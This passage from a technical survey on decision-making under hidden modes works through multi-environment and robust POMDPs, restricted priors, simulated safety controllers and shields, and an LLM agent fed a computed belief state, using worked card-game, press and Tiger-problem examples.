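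In the theorem, the agent can draw a whole policy at random before the game starts, whereas an ordinary policy randomises one action at a time. Bordais and Raskin show that for any random choice among policies, some ordinary policy has the same success probability in every mode. One such policy takes each action with the probability that the randomly chosen policy would take it, given the record so far.

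By this result, a designer who knows nothing about the prior can guarantee an average success probability of at least the worst-mode value $W$. No policy gives a higher guarantee that holds for every prior.

### Computing the two values

Bordais and Raskin approximate the prior value using the fact that a belief about a fixed mode tends to concentrate. Each time the agent takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ between the true mode and another mode, the log-odds of the other mode fall on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. With finitely many states and actions, this divergence has a positive lower bound. So after enough such actions, the probability of at least one mode is almost certainly close to zero, whatever the policy.

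The algorithm then drops that mode and rescales the other probabilities. This changes the value by at most the dropped mode's probability, by the bound on changes in $V$. In the card game with even starting odds, a lead of seven draws leaves one mode with a probability of 1/129, so dropping that mode changes the value by less than 0.8 percentage points. The algorithm continues until one mode remains. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, which the algorithm can solve efficiently.

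The memory this takes depends on how similar the modes are. Distinguishing an alarm rate of 0.500 from one of 0.501 takes on the order of a million readings, and each further binary digit in the rates can halve the difference, which quadruples the readings needed. Bordais and Raskin show that the approximation problem is in PSPACE if the input gives probabilities in unary, where the number 1,000 is written as a thousand marks. This means that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. In ordinary binary notation, the input is much shorter, and their bound on memory becomes exponential in its length. The unary result therefore mostly shows that the method is manageable when the probabilities are simple.

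The same method approximates the worst-mode value by computing the prior value at many priors and taking the lowest. The bound on changes in $V$ ensures that the lowest value on a sufficiently fine grid is close to the true minimum. With two modes, the search is short. Because $V$ is a convex function of the prior, comparing its values at two points inside an interval lets the algorithm discard a third of the interval. If the computed values are exact, 18 such steps locate a worst prior to within 0.001. With five modes and an error of 0.01, the grid in the proof contains more than a hundred billion priors. The algorithm can examine these one at a time, so it needs little memory but may take a very long time.

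Even with two modes and probabilities written in unary, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the approximation problem unless P equals NP. Raskin adds that nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide exactly whether either value reaches a given threshold.

Many comparable questions about general POMDPs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. One example, for goals over an unlimited time without discounting, is deciding whether the value is at least some threshold or clearly below it. The hidden state of a general POMDP can keep changing, so the agent's belief need not concentrate and the algorithm might never be able to drop a state.

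Bordais and Raskin's results extend to any POMDP in which an agent that knows the hidden state can always keep track of it afterwards, although the equivalent fixed-mode model may be exponentially larger. A press that can develop a fault unnoticed lacks this property, so the approximation theorem does not cover it.

### Hidden states as well as hidden modes

In many problems, the agent can't see the full state even within a single mode. For example, experts on protecting an endangered bird may disagree about how its population changes, and nobody can count the birds exactly. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* studies such problems. Each expert supplies a POMDP, and the designer wants one policy that does well in all of them without assigning probabilities to the experts. Performance is the expected reward, either over a fixed number of steps or with discounting.

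The paper reduces the problem to a single POMDP with a set of possible starting beliefs. The hidden state now includes the identity of the correct expert, and an adversary chooses its starting distribution. The reduction also works in reverse, by treating each possible starting state as a separate environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses the version with several starting states as its definition because that version is technically the simplest.

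A problem whose environments differ in their sensors can likewise be converted into one whose environments differ in their transitions, using a moderately larger model. The reverse conversion enlarges the model more because the new hidden state has to track all the environments in parallel, so three environments with ten states each produce 1,000 combined states. The rewards may also have to differ between environments.

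The paper finds the robust policy using the lines from Smallwood and Sondik's theorem. Each complete plan has one expected payoff for each starting state, like a row of the card-game table. A first linear program finds the prior at which the best plan has the lowest average payoff. A second finds the probabilities for choosing among the plans that maximize $v$, the lowest expected payoff across starting states. The two programs give the same value, as in the minimax theorem.

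In the card game, the first program may return any prior from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3), while the second always returns the policy of guessing the card drawn. In Raskin's two-action problem, the second program returns the policy that takes each action with probability one half. The designer should therefore use the second program to obtain the policy, and the first only to see which prior is worst.

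Listing every plan is practical only for very small problems. With three actions and two possible observations, there are more than 14 million four-step plans before the algorithm discards any inferior ones. For longer problems, the paper adapts heuristic search value iteration, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief and tightens them by exploring from a starting belief. After each search, the adapted version recalculates the worst starting belief and searches from there next. It stops when the two bounds are close at the current worst belief. In benchmark tests, its running time rose sharply with the number of environments.

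The experts' rewards must also be on the same scale. If one expert's rewards are in much larger units than the others', the comparison between environments changes, and the policy may favour one environment for no good reason.

Raskin reports that deciding the value of a multi-environment POMDP is PSPACE-complete over a fixed number of steps and undecidable over unlimited time, as it is for general POMDPs. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) finds that some of the easier classes of POMDP remain tractable when the model has several environments.

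### Adversaries who can choose again

If the designer knows only that each probability lies in some range, a finite list of models may omit the true one. Robust POMDPs, as in Takayuki Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), instead allow a whole set of transition and observation models. Soroush Saghafian's *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes* (2018) also plans with a set of models, but does not assume that the worst one always applies.

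The designer has to decide whether the adversary chooses a model from such a set once or again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas the effect of wind can change during the flight. The paper also allows intermediate cases, such as a town that tries out several positions for its drone monitors before fixing them.

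The card game with one draw shows how much depends on this choice.

| When the adversary chooses the duplicated card | Best policy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the draw | Guess the card drawn | 2/3 |
| Again after the draw, without seeing the guess | Toss a coin | 1/2 |
| Again after seeing the guess | Any | 0 |

If the adversary can swap the deck after the draw, the card drawn carries no information about the deck that decides the game. If he also sees the guess before swapping, he can always make it wrong. The press is permanently either normal or faulty, but an adversary who can choose the mode again at each step could generate the alarm readings from the normal mode and the accidents from the faulty mode. A controller designed against this adversary would ignore the alarm.

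Bovy and colleagues prove that these assumptions about the adversary can change the optimal value. In one of their examples, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 66⅔ if the adversary fixes the unknown probabilities at the start, and 65½ if it can change them at each step. In another, the value is 150 if the adversary chooses before seeing the agent's action and 30 if it chooses afterwards.

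In robust MDPs, where the agent sees the state, the first distinction often disappears. If the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, the agent has an optimal policy that needs no memory. Against this policy, the adversary faces the same situation at every visit to a state and gains nothing by changing its choice. In a POMDP, the agent's actions usually depend on earlier observations, so the adversary can gain by basing its choices on them too.

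Bovy and colleagues classify Osogami's method as one with a repeated adversary who sees the agent's action. They note that Saghafian defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model, but solves it with a method that lets the model change at each step. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* describes existing robust-POMDP algorithms as unsuitable or too conservative for modes that never change, because the algorithms allow such changes.

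A player can face the same difficulty without an adversary if she plans again after each observation. Suppose she knows only that the probability $x$ of a duplicated card 1 is between 0.2 and 0.6. Before the draw, the plan with the best guarantee is to guess the card drawn, which wins 2/3 of the time for every $x$. If she then draws card 1 and updates every prior in the range, her probabilities that card 1 is the duplicate run from 1/3 to 3/4. Guessing card 1 now guarantees a success probability of only 1/3, while tossing a coin guarantees 1/2, so she abandons her plan and tosses a coin.

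This happens because, before the draw, a low $x$ makes card 1 less likely to be drawn and more likely to be misleading if it is. Once she has drawn card 1, only the second effect remains. If she draws card 2 instead, she still follows it. A player who replans this way wins with probability 1/3 if card 1 is duplicated and 5/6 if card 2 is. At $x=0.6$, she wins 53% of the time, compared with 67% under the original plan.

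Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) that replanning does not overturn the original plan if the set of distributions is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of the allowed probabilities for the next observation with the allowed beliefs after it. Any set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can make the worst case much worse. If the player starts by allowing every $x$ from 0 to 1, the added combinations include one in which the card drawn is always the wrong one. Her best plan is then to toss a coin from the start, which is consistent but makes no use of the draw.

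When the mode is fixed, a designer can avoid both problems by computing one policy against a one-time adversary and making the agent keep to it. When conditions can change at every step, as wind does, the repeated adversary may be the better model.

### Excessive caution and restricted sets of priors

Even against a one-time adversary, the robust policy can be very cautious. In the earlier example of a two-speed press whose alarm is silent at slow speed, full speed loses an average of 3 units per cycle if the press is faulty, while slow speed always earns 1. A policy that maximises earnings in the worst mode therefore runs the press slowly forever, even if only one press in a million is faulty. Similarly, if 99 decks in 100 favour card 2, a player who guesses that the deck favours the card she drew wins 67% of her games, while always guessing card 2 would win 99%.

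This loss is smaller when gathering evidence carries little penalty. When the player may draw until one card leads by seven, she wins more than 99% of her games with either deck, so she loses almost nothing by planning for the worst. Evidence on the two-speed press always carries a risk, because the only informative speed is the dangerous one.

The usual response to the criticism that these guarantees are too cautious is to allow only plausible priors. The definition in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* permits any set of starting beliefs, although the paper's main theorems and algorithms cover sets that contain every distribution over some group of states. Linear limits on the prior, such as "at most one press in ten is faulty", add constraints to the first linear program. With that limit, running the two-speed press at full speed earns at least 1.5 units per cycle on average, so the controller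 no longer has to run it slowly.

The next table gives the best policy in the card game for several ranges of the probability that card 1 is duplicated, when the player has one draw or three. The guaranteed average is the lowest average success probability over the range.

| Draws | Range allowed for card 1 | Best policy | Guaranteed average | Wins if card 1 is duplicated | Wins if card 2 is duplicated |
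|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Always guess card 2 | 70.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Guess the card drawn | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Guess the card drawn | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Guess card 2 unless all three draws show card 1 | 76.3% | 29.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Guess the majority | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

With one draw, restricting the range of priors to between 0.2 and 0.4 makes no difference. Restricting it to between 0.2 and 0.3 raises the guaranteed average by 3.3 percentage points, but the player then never wins in the first mode, where the deck favours card 1. The policy changes when the upper limit passes 1/3, so a small disagreement about the range can decide whether the player ever wins in that mode. Three draws allow a compromise, but it is still much less likely to succeed in the first mode than guessing the majority.

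This follows from the earlier bound for a single mode, $p_e\le\delta/b(e)$. With a set of priors, $b(e)$ becomes the largest probability that any prior in the set gives the mode. In the first row, that probability and the limit on average failure are both 0.3, so the bound is 100%, which is also the actual failure probability. Excluding priors that give a mode substantial weight therefore weakens the protection in that mode, even though the mode stays on the list.

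The reply also requires good reasons for the range. With the earlier sample of 900 presses, a designer can defend a range of about three percentage points either side of her estimate for further presses from the same source, but not for a single unusual machine. If the range is wrong, the average can also fall below its guaranteed level. If 60% of decks favour card 1, a player who trusts the range 0.2 to 0.3 and always guesses card 2 wins only 40% of her games.

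A designer who wants a compromise between the average and the worst mode can instead set a minimum success probability for each mode and maximise the average subject to it. In the game with one draw, suppose she requires the player to win at least half the time with either deck and uses the prior (1/4, 3/4) for the average. The best policy guesses card 2 regardless of the draw in a randomly chosen quarter of games and guesses the card drawn in the rest. It wins 50% of the time if card 1 is duplicated and 75% if card 2 is, an average of 68.75%. The 50% minimum still holds if the prior is wrong, though the average may change.

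## Simulation experiments with hidden modes and wrong models

Proofs and exact calculations usually apply to simplified controllers. A simulation can test a complete controller, including its approximations, and the experimenter can set exactly how late or wrong the controller's information about the mode is. The results cover only the tasks and errors tested.

### A controller that learns of a fault late

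In a jump Markov linear system, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, with coefficients that depend on a hidden mode, which follows a Markov chain. *Feasibility-Guided Safety-Aware Model Predictive Control for Jump Markov Linear Systems* (Laouar, Ho and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller for such systems and tests it in simulation on a spacecraft and a six-rotor drone. Like other model predictive controllers, it plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first and then plans again.

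Its safety check uses a barrier function $\beta$, which measures the remaining safety margin, such as the distance to a wall. Every planned step must satisfy

$$\beta(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,\beta(x_k).$$

Laouar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, so the margin can shrink by at most 5% per step. A drone 1 metre from a wall must still be at least 0.95 metres away after one step and 0.60 metres after ten.

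The plan has to satisfy this condition in every mode on the controller's list. Since the controller may not know the current mode, the first few commands must also be the same in all modes, and the number of these shared commands is called the consensus horizon. A horizon of one step is right if the controller will know the mode after that step. Setting the horizon to the full length of the plan allows for the possibility that the controller never learns the mode.

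A long horizon can make the problem impossible to solve. Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a shaft. In the normal mode it moves as commanded, but in the faulty mode it also drifts 0.3 metres to the right at each step. If the commands are the same in both modes, the two predicted positions move 0.3 metres further apart at each step. Both can stay within the limit for six steps, when they are 1.8 metres apart, but not for seven, when they are 2.1 metres apart.

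Laouar and colleagues therefore use the longest feasible horizon at each step. They find it by binary search, which works because lengthening the horizon only adds constraints, so any horizon shorter than a feasible one is also feasible.

The mode probabilities affect only the cost that the plan minimises. Even if they are wrong, the next command satisfies the barrier condition in every listed mode, provided that at least one shared step is feasible and the state estimate is accurate. But a suitable command may not exist at the following step. Laouar and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and do not prove that it keeps the system safe indefinitely.

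In the spacecraft task, a chaser approaches a satellite that may change its orbital rate, and must stay behind it. In the other task, a drone descends a mineshaft and may lose one of two rotors. Each trial included one mode switch, which the controller learned about only after a delay. The next table compares the adaptive rule with three simpler ones.

| Rule | Spacecraft successes (of 336) | Average cost | Drone successes (of 108) | Average cost |
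|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the most probable mode only | 65 (19%) | 2.54 | 58 (54%) | 4.74 |
| Share the first command | 188 (56%) | 2.05 | 40 (37%) | 5.81 |
| Share every command | 230 (68%) | 2.29 | 21 (19%) | 4.94 |
| Share as many as feasible | 336 (100%) | 1.95 | 108 (100%) | 3.92 |

Among the simpler rules, full sharing worked best for the spacecraft and worst for the drone, whose modes differ more and whose safe region is smaller. A fixed horizon tuned on one task could therefore be a poor choice for the other.

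The perfect scores would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure rates of up to 0.9% for the spacecraft and 2.7% for the drone if the trials had been independent random draws, but the trials covered a grid of settings. Going by the stated ranges, one of the seven alternative orbital rates was the same as the normal rate, so the switch changed nothing in about a seventh of the spacecraft trials.

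The experiment tests late detection, but not a wrong prior or a wrong switching model. The simulation used an "oracle" that reported the mode correctly after a set delay, instead of a Bayesian filter. The planner holds the mode probabilities constant over its horizon, so it does not use the switching probabilities. In practice, a wrong switching model could cause much longer delays. In the earlier press example, assuming a fixed mode increased the delay from about 4.5 cycles to about 100. The drone's controller had both possible rotor failures on its list, so the trials do not show how it would respond to the loss of a third rotor.

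Computation speed would be another obstacle on a real drone. The simulation used 0.05-second steps, which require 20 commands per second, but the adaptive controller computed only about 11 per second on a 3.7 GHz processor. Laouar and colleagues suggest running the search in parallel, or starting from one shared step and lengthening the horizon until time runs out.

### A shield that estimates hidden parameters

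The drone's controller had a complete model of each mode. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose dynamics depend on unknown parameters, such as the strength of gravity, that stay fixed within an episode. These parameters act as a fixed mode that can take a continuous range of values.

The robot predicts its next state as a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned in advance. It finds the weights by a least-squares fit to the state changes it has seen in the current episode. These weights serve as its estimate of the hidden dynamics, in place of a probability for each value. The policy uses them to propose actions, and a shield uses them to check those actions.

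If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, the shield lets the policy act without a check. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action by the predicted safety margin minus an allowance for error, then picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the highest-scoring action.

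The error allowance comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets a limit on the next error from the sizes of past errors. To keep the failure probability at $\delta$ after $t$ predictions, it uses the error ranked $\lceil(t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ from the smallest. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%, so after 100 predictions the limit is the 99th smallest error. With fewer than 49 past errors, this rank is higher than the number of errors, and the method gives no finite limit. The shield subtracts twice the limit, because its predictions of the robot's position and of the obstacle's position can both be wrong. (They use an adaptive version that also adjusts the limit over time.)

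If $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check, their theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta).$$

If a safe action always exists, the bound is 2%, which allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no action passes at 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. The bound applies separately to each value of the hidden parameters, although $\bar\epsilon$ may be higher for some values. Because the bound is a long-run average, it does not protect against an early accident. The shield collects errors for the first 100 steps of each episode and does not apply the conformal allowance until after that.

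The theorem assumes that past prediction errors are representative of the next one. Kwon and colleagues justify this by keeping the hidden parameters fixed within each episode. But prediction errors may still grow when a robot moves from open floor into a crowded corner, even if the robot's dynamics have not changed.

The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. In training, the factors that scaled gravity and the other hidden quantities ranged from 0.25 to 1.75. The tests outside this range used factors between 0.1 and 0.25 or between 1.75 and 2.5, and had more obstacles. Kwon and colleagues trained each method three times and ran 100 test episodes with each resulting policy.

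The experiments compared the new method with four established methods for safe reinforcement learning, which were given the true hidden parameters that the new method had to infer. In the plotted results, the new method was in or near the region of high reward and few violations on all the tasks outside the training range. It combined the shield with a training objective that rewards safe actions, and did better than either part alone. Two of the established methods earned high rewards but had many violations, while another had few violations but earned little reward.

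The comparison suggests that inferring the parameters had little downside, at least in these tasks. In a separate test, policies that used the inferred weights often performed about as well as those given the true parameters, and sometimes better. The shield ran its full check on 6% to 23% of steps and lengthened an episode by at most 14%.

Values outside the training range are a mild form of a missing mode. The learned functions may still fit the new dynamics approximately, and if they fit badly, the larger prediction errors increase the shield's allowance. The tests changed the dynamics and the number of obstacles together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the remaining violations. The hidden parameters never changed during an episode, so the results provide little evidence about faults that develop while the robot is moving.

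### Planning for the wrong environment

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* compares robust planning with planning for a single wrong mode. One of its benchmarks extends RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover crosses a grid to collect valuable rocks. The rover can check rocks from a distance with a noisy sensor. Each environment specifies which rocks are valuable, so if one rock out of three is valuable, there are three environments.

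In the experiment, the robust policy's guaranteed reward was close to the best reward achievable with full knowledge of the environment, and far above the worst result of a policy that was optimal for the wrong environment.

The experiment tests a prior that assigns zero probability to the true mode, so the planner has no reason to check the rocks. The total variation distance from the true prior is then 1. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.95, the halved version of Kara and Yüksel's bound limits the loss to $40C$, where $C$ is the range of rewards per step. But the loss can never exceed $20C$, so the bound is uninformative here. A planner with a uniform prior over the environments would be a stronger baseline to compare with the robust policy, because it would also have a reason to check the rocks.

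The small loss from robust planning is consistent with the earlier card game with many draws, since the rover can also gather evidence before it commits. The result would be much worse in a task like the two-speed press, where gathering evidence is dangerous.

The robust policy takes longer to compute. On a three-by-three grid with one valuable rock, the algorithm took 2.1 times as long as solving all the individual problems when there were two environments, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four. On a seven-by-seven grid with the rocks near the start, it took 21 minutes with two environments and had not finished after an hour with three.

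The other benchmark concerns experts who disagree about an endangered bird. The algorithm usually finished sooner when they disagreed only about the observations than when they disagreed only about how the population changes. In one case with four experts and three population states, it solved the version with uncertain observations in two minutes. After an hour on the version with uncertain population changes, it had only narrowed the value to between about 20.5 and 28.3.

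These times are for deliberately difficult cases. When the experimenters randomly generated 100 small problems about birds, with experts who disagreed about the population changes, the algorithm solved 65 of the problems in under 30 seconds.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

A designer who faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior instead of planning for the worst one. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this approach, called meta-learning, in simulated bandit problems. The agent explores during early tasks, uses the results to estimate the task distribution, and uses this estimate as its prior in later tasks.

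In the experiments, learning a prior from earlier tasks improved performance. Estimating the prior's higher moments as well as its averages also helped. These moments include the correlations between the rewards of different actions. In problems where the actions had related rewards, the knowledge gradient, a one-step lookahead rule, did better than Thompson sampling.

A small example, calculated directly, shows why correlations matter. One of two slot machines pays 1 unit on every play and the other pays nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. An agent that has learned only the averages knows that each machine pays with probability 1/2 but treats the machines as independent. It therefore gives probability 1/4 to both machines paying and 1/4 to neither paying, although both cases are impossible. The total variation distance between its prior and the true one is 0.5.

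With the correct prior, Thompson sampling identifies the winning machine after one play and earns 9.5 units on average over ten plays. The wrong prior also allows for both machines winning or both losing, so an agent that finds the winner first may still try the other machine, and one that finds the loser first may play it again. Average earnings fall to 8.87 units, a loss of 0.63. The earlier bound for Thompson sampling with a wrong prior allows a loss of 100 units, although the agent cannot lose more than 10.

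A rule that looks one step ahead also does better in the earlier guide machine example, because it would play the guide machine at once. Such rules have a weaker guarantee against errors in the prior, but the simulations suggest that a designer should not choose between rules by their worst-case bounds alone.

### A language model with an external filter

A large language model can also choose actions in a partially observed task. Usually it receives a growing text record of earlier actions and observations and must infer from it what is probably true. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) instead calculates the belief in a separate program, using the ordinary prediction and correction steps. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities, a fixed description of the task and an instruction to choose the action with the best expected immediate reward.

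Their main theorem is that this arrangement is a valid policy for the POMDP, because the language model's choice depends only on the belief. Two records that lead to the same belief therefore give the same action probabilities, however they are worded. The theorem does not imply that the language model chooses good actions.

Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare the engine with six other agents, run ten variants and repeat the work on an openly available model. Their budget covered only two of the other agents and three variants, and they did not repeat the work. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models might perform differently with or without the engine.

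One task was the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP example with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Each agent received one reading before choosing its first action, and the episode ended when it opened a door. The next table gives the results of 40 episodes per agent.

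| Agent | Safe door opened | Average extra listens | Mean discounted return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the latest reading | 32 (80%) | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Keeps notes on its belief in words | 32 (80%) | 0 | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) |
| Receives the calculated belief | 38 (95%) | 1.45 | 3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) |

The two simpler agents always opened a door immediately, which should succeed 85% of the time. An agent that waits until one side leads by two readings should succeed 97% of the time after about 1.7 extra listens. The engine's results are close to those figures, which suggests the language model used the probabilities sensibly.

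The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks from the averages. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that only the engine's interval excludes zero, but in their table that interval includes zero. Fisher's exact test on the success counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, although it doesn't account for the agents having faced matching episodes. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the engine with the same settings for 25 episodes, it opened the safe door 84% of the time and had a mean return of −9.2.

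The comparison with written notes is also hard to interpret. The notes agent's recorded belief was one half throughout, but the software recorded one half by default whenever it could not read a probability from the notes. The agent may have failed to update its belief, or it may have written an updated belief in a form the software could not read.

In the other task, the agent attacks a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, and learns about them from unreliable scans. The mean return was −2.8 for the engine, −5.4 for the agent that saw only the latest observation, and 7.9 for the agent that kept notes, and all three confidence intervals overlapped widely. The engine compromised 2.5 machines and the notes agent 2.45. These results do not show that an exact belief improved returns in the larger task.

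Two of the variants removed a step of the belief update. Without the correction step, the belief in the Tiger problem stayed at one half. The agent was still listening at the time limit in 23 of 25 episodes, and it opened the safe door only once. Removing this step is equivalent to assuming that the readings carry no information, which is an extreme error in the observation model.

Removing the prediction step is equivalent to assuming a fixed mode. That assumption was correct here, because the tiger never moved before a door opened and the simulated network machines never changed state. The variant therefore did exactly the same calculation as the ordinary engine. Its mean return in the Tiger problem was still −0.2, compared with −9.2 for the ordinary engine in the same set of runs. The difference shows roughly how much results can vary by chance over 25 episodes.

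### A wrong prior in the Tiger problem

Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned a variant with a wrong prior but did not run it. The next table gives the likely effect of a wrong prior in the Tiger problem, calculated for an agent that opens a door once it is 95% sure the door is safe. The calculation assumes that the agent can listen as often as it likes and that each door is in fact equally likely to be safe.

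| Error in the agent's model | Chance of the tiger, by the agent's model | Actual chance of the tiger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Prior of 0.9 that the left door is safe | 2.2% | 9.0% |
| Assumes readings are 85% accurate when they are 70% accurate | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| Prior of 1 that the left door is safe | 0% | 50% |

With the prior of 0.9, the agent opens the left door after a single reading in favour of it, but opens the right door only when the readings favouring the right lead by three. The agent therefore meets the tiger only 0.5% of the time when the left door is safe, but 17.6% of the time when the right door is. The average risk is three times the risk with the correct prior.

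The ratio bound works well here. The true probability that the right door is safe is five times the assumed one, so the actual risk is at most five times the predicted 2.2%, or about 10.8%, while the additive bound allows a risk of up to 42%. For the error in the readings, the earlier bound on model errors grows by 0.15 per reading and exceeds 1 after seven readings, so it is of little use.

Chattopadhayay and Halder write that when the model is misspecified, "none of the guarantees survive". This is true of their own theorem, which would then describe the assumed model instead of the real environment. But the ratio bound still gives a guarantee for an agent with the prior of 0.9, provided its observation model is correct. With a prior of 1, the ratio is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

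### From simulation to field trials

None of these experiments used a physical machine. Laouar and colleagues plan hardware tests, and Kwon and colleagues name physical robots as a next step.

Field trials would test assumptions built into a simulation, such as the sensor's error rates and the list of modes. But the trials need many repetitions when accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of an accident is below 0.1% per trial, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without an accident.

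A guarantee that covers every mode requires that many trials in each one. If one press in a hundred is faulty, a tester who picks presses at random needs about 300,000 to get 3,000 faulty ones. She can test fewer by installing faulty parts on purpose, but those parts may not produce the same vibrations as natural faults. She would then need separate records of natural faults to check the observation model.
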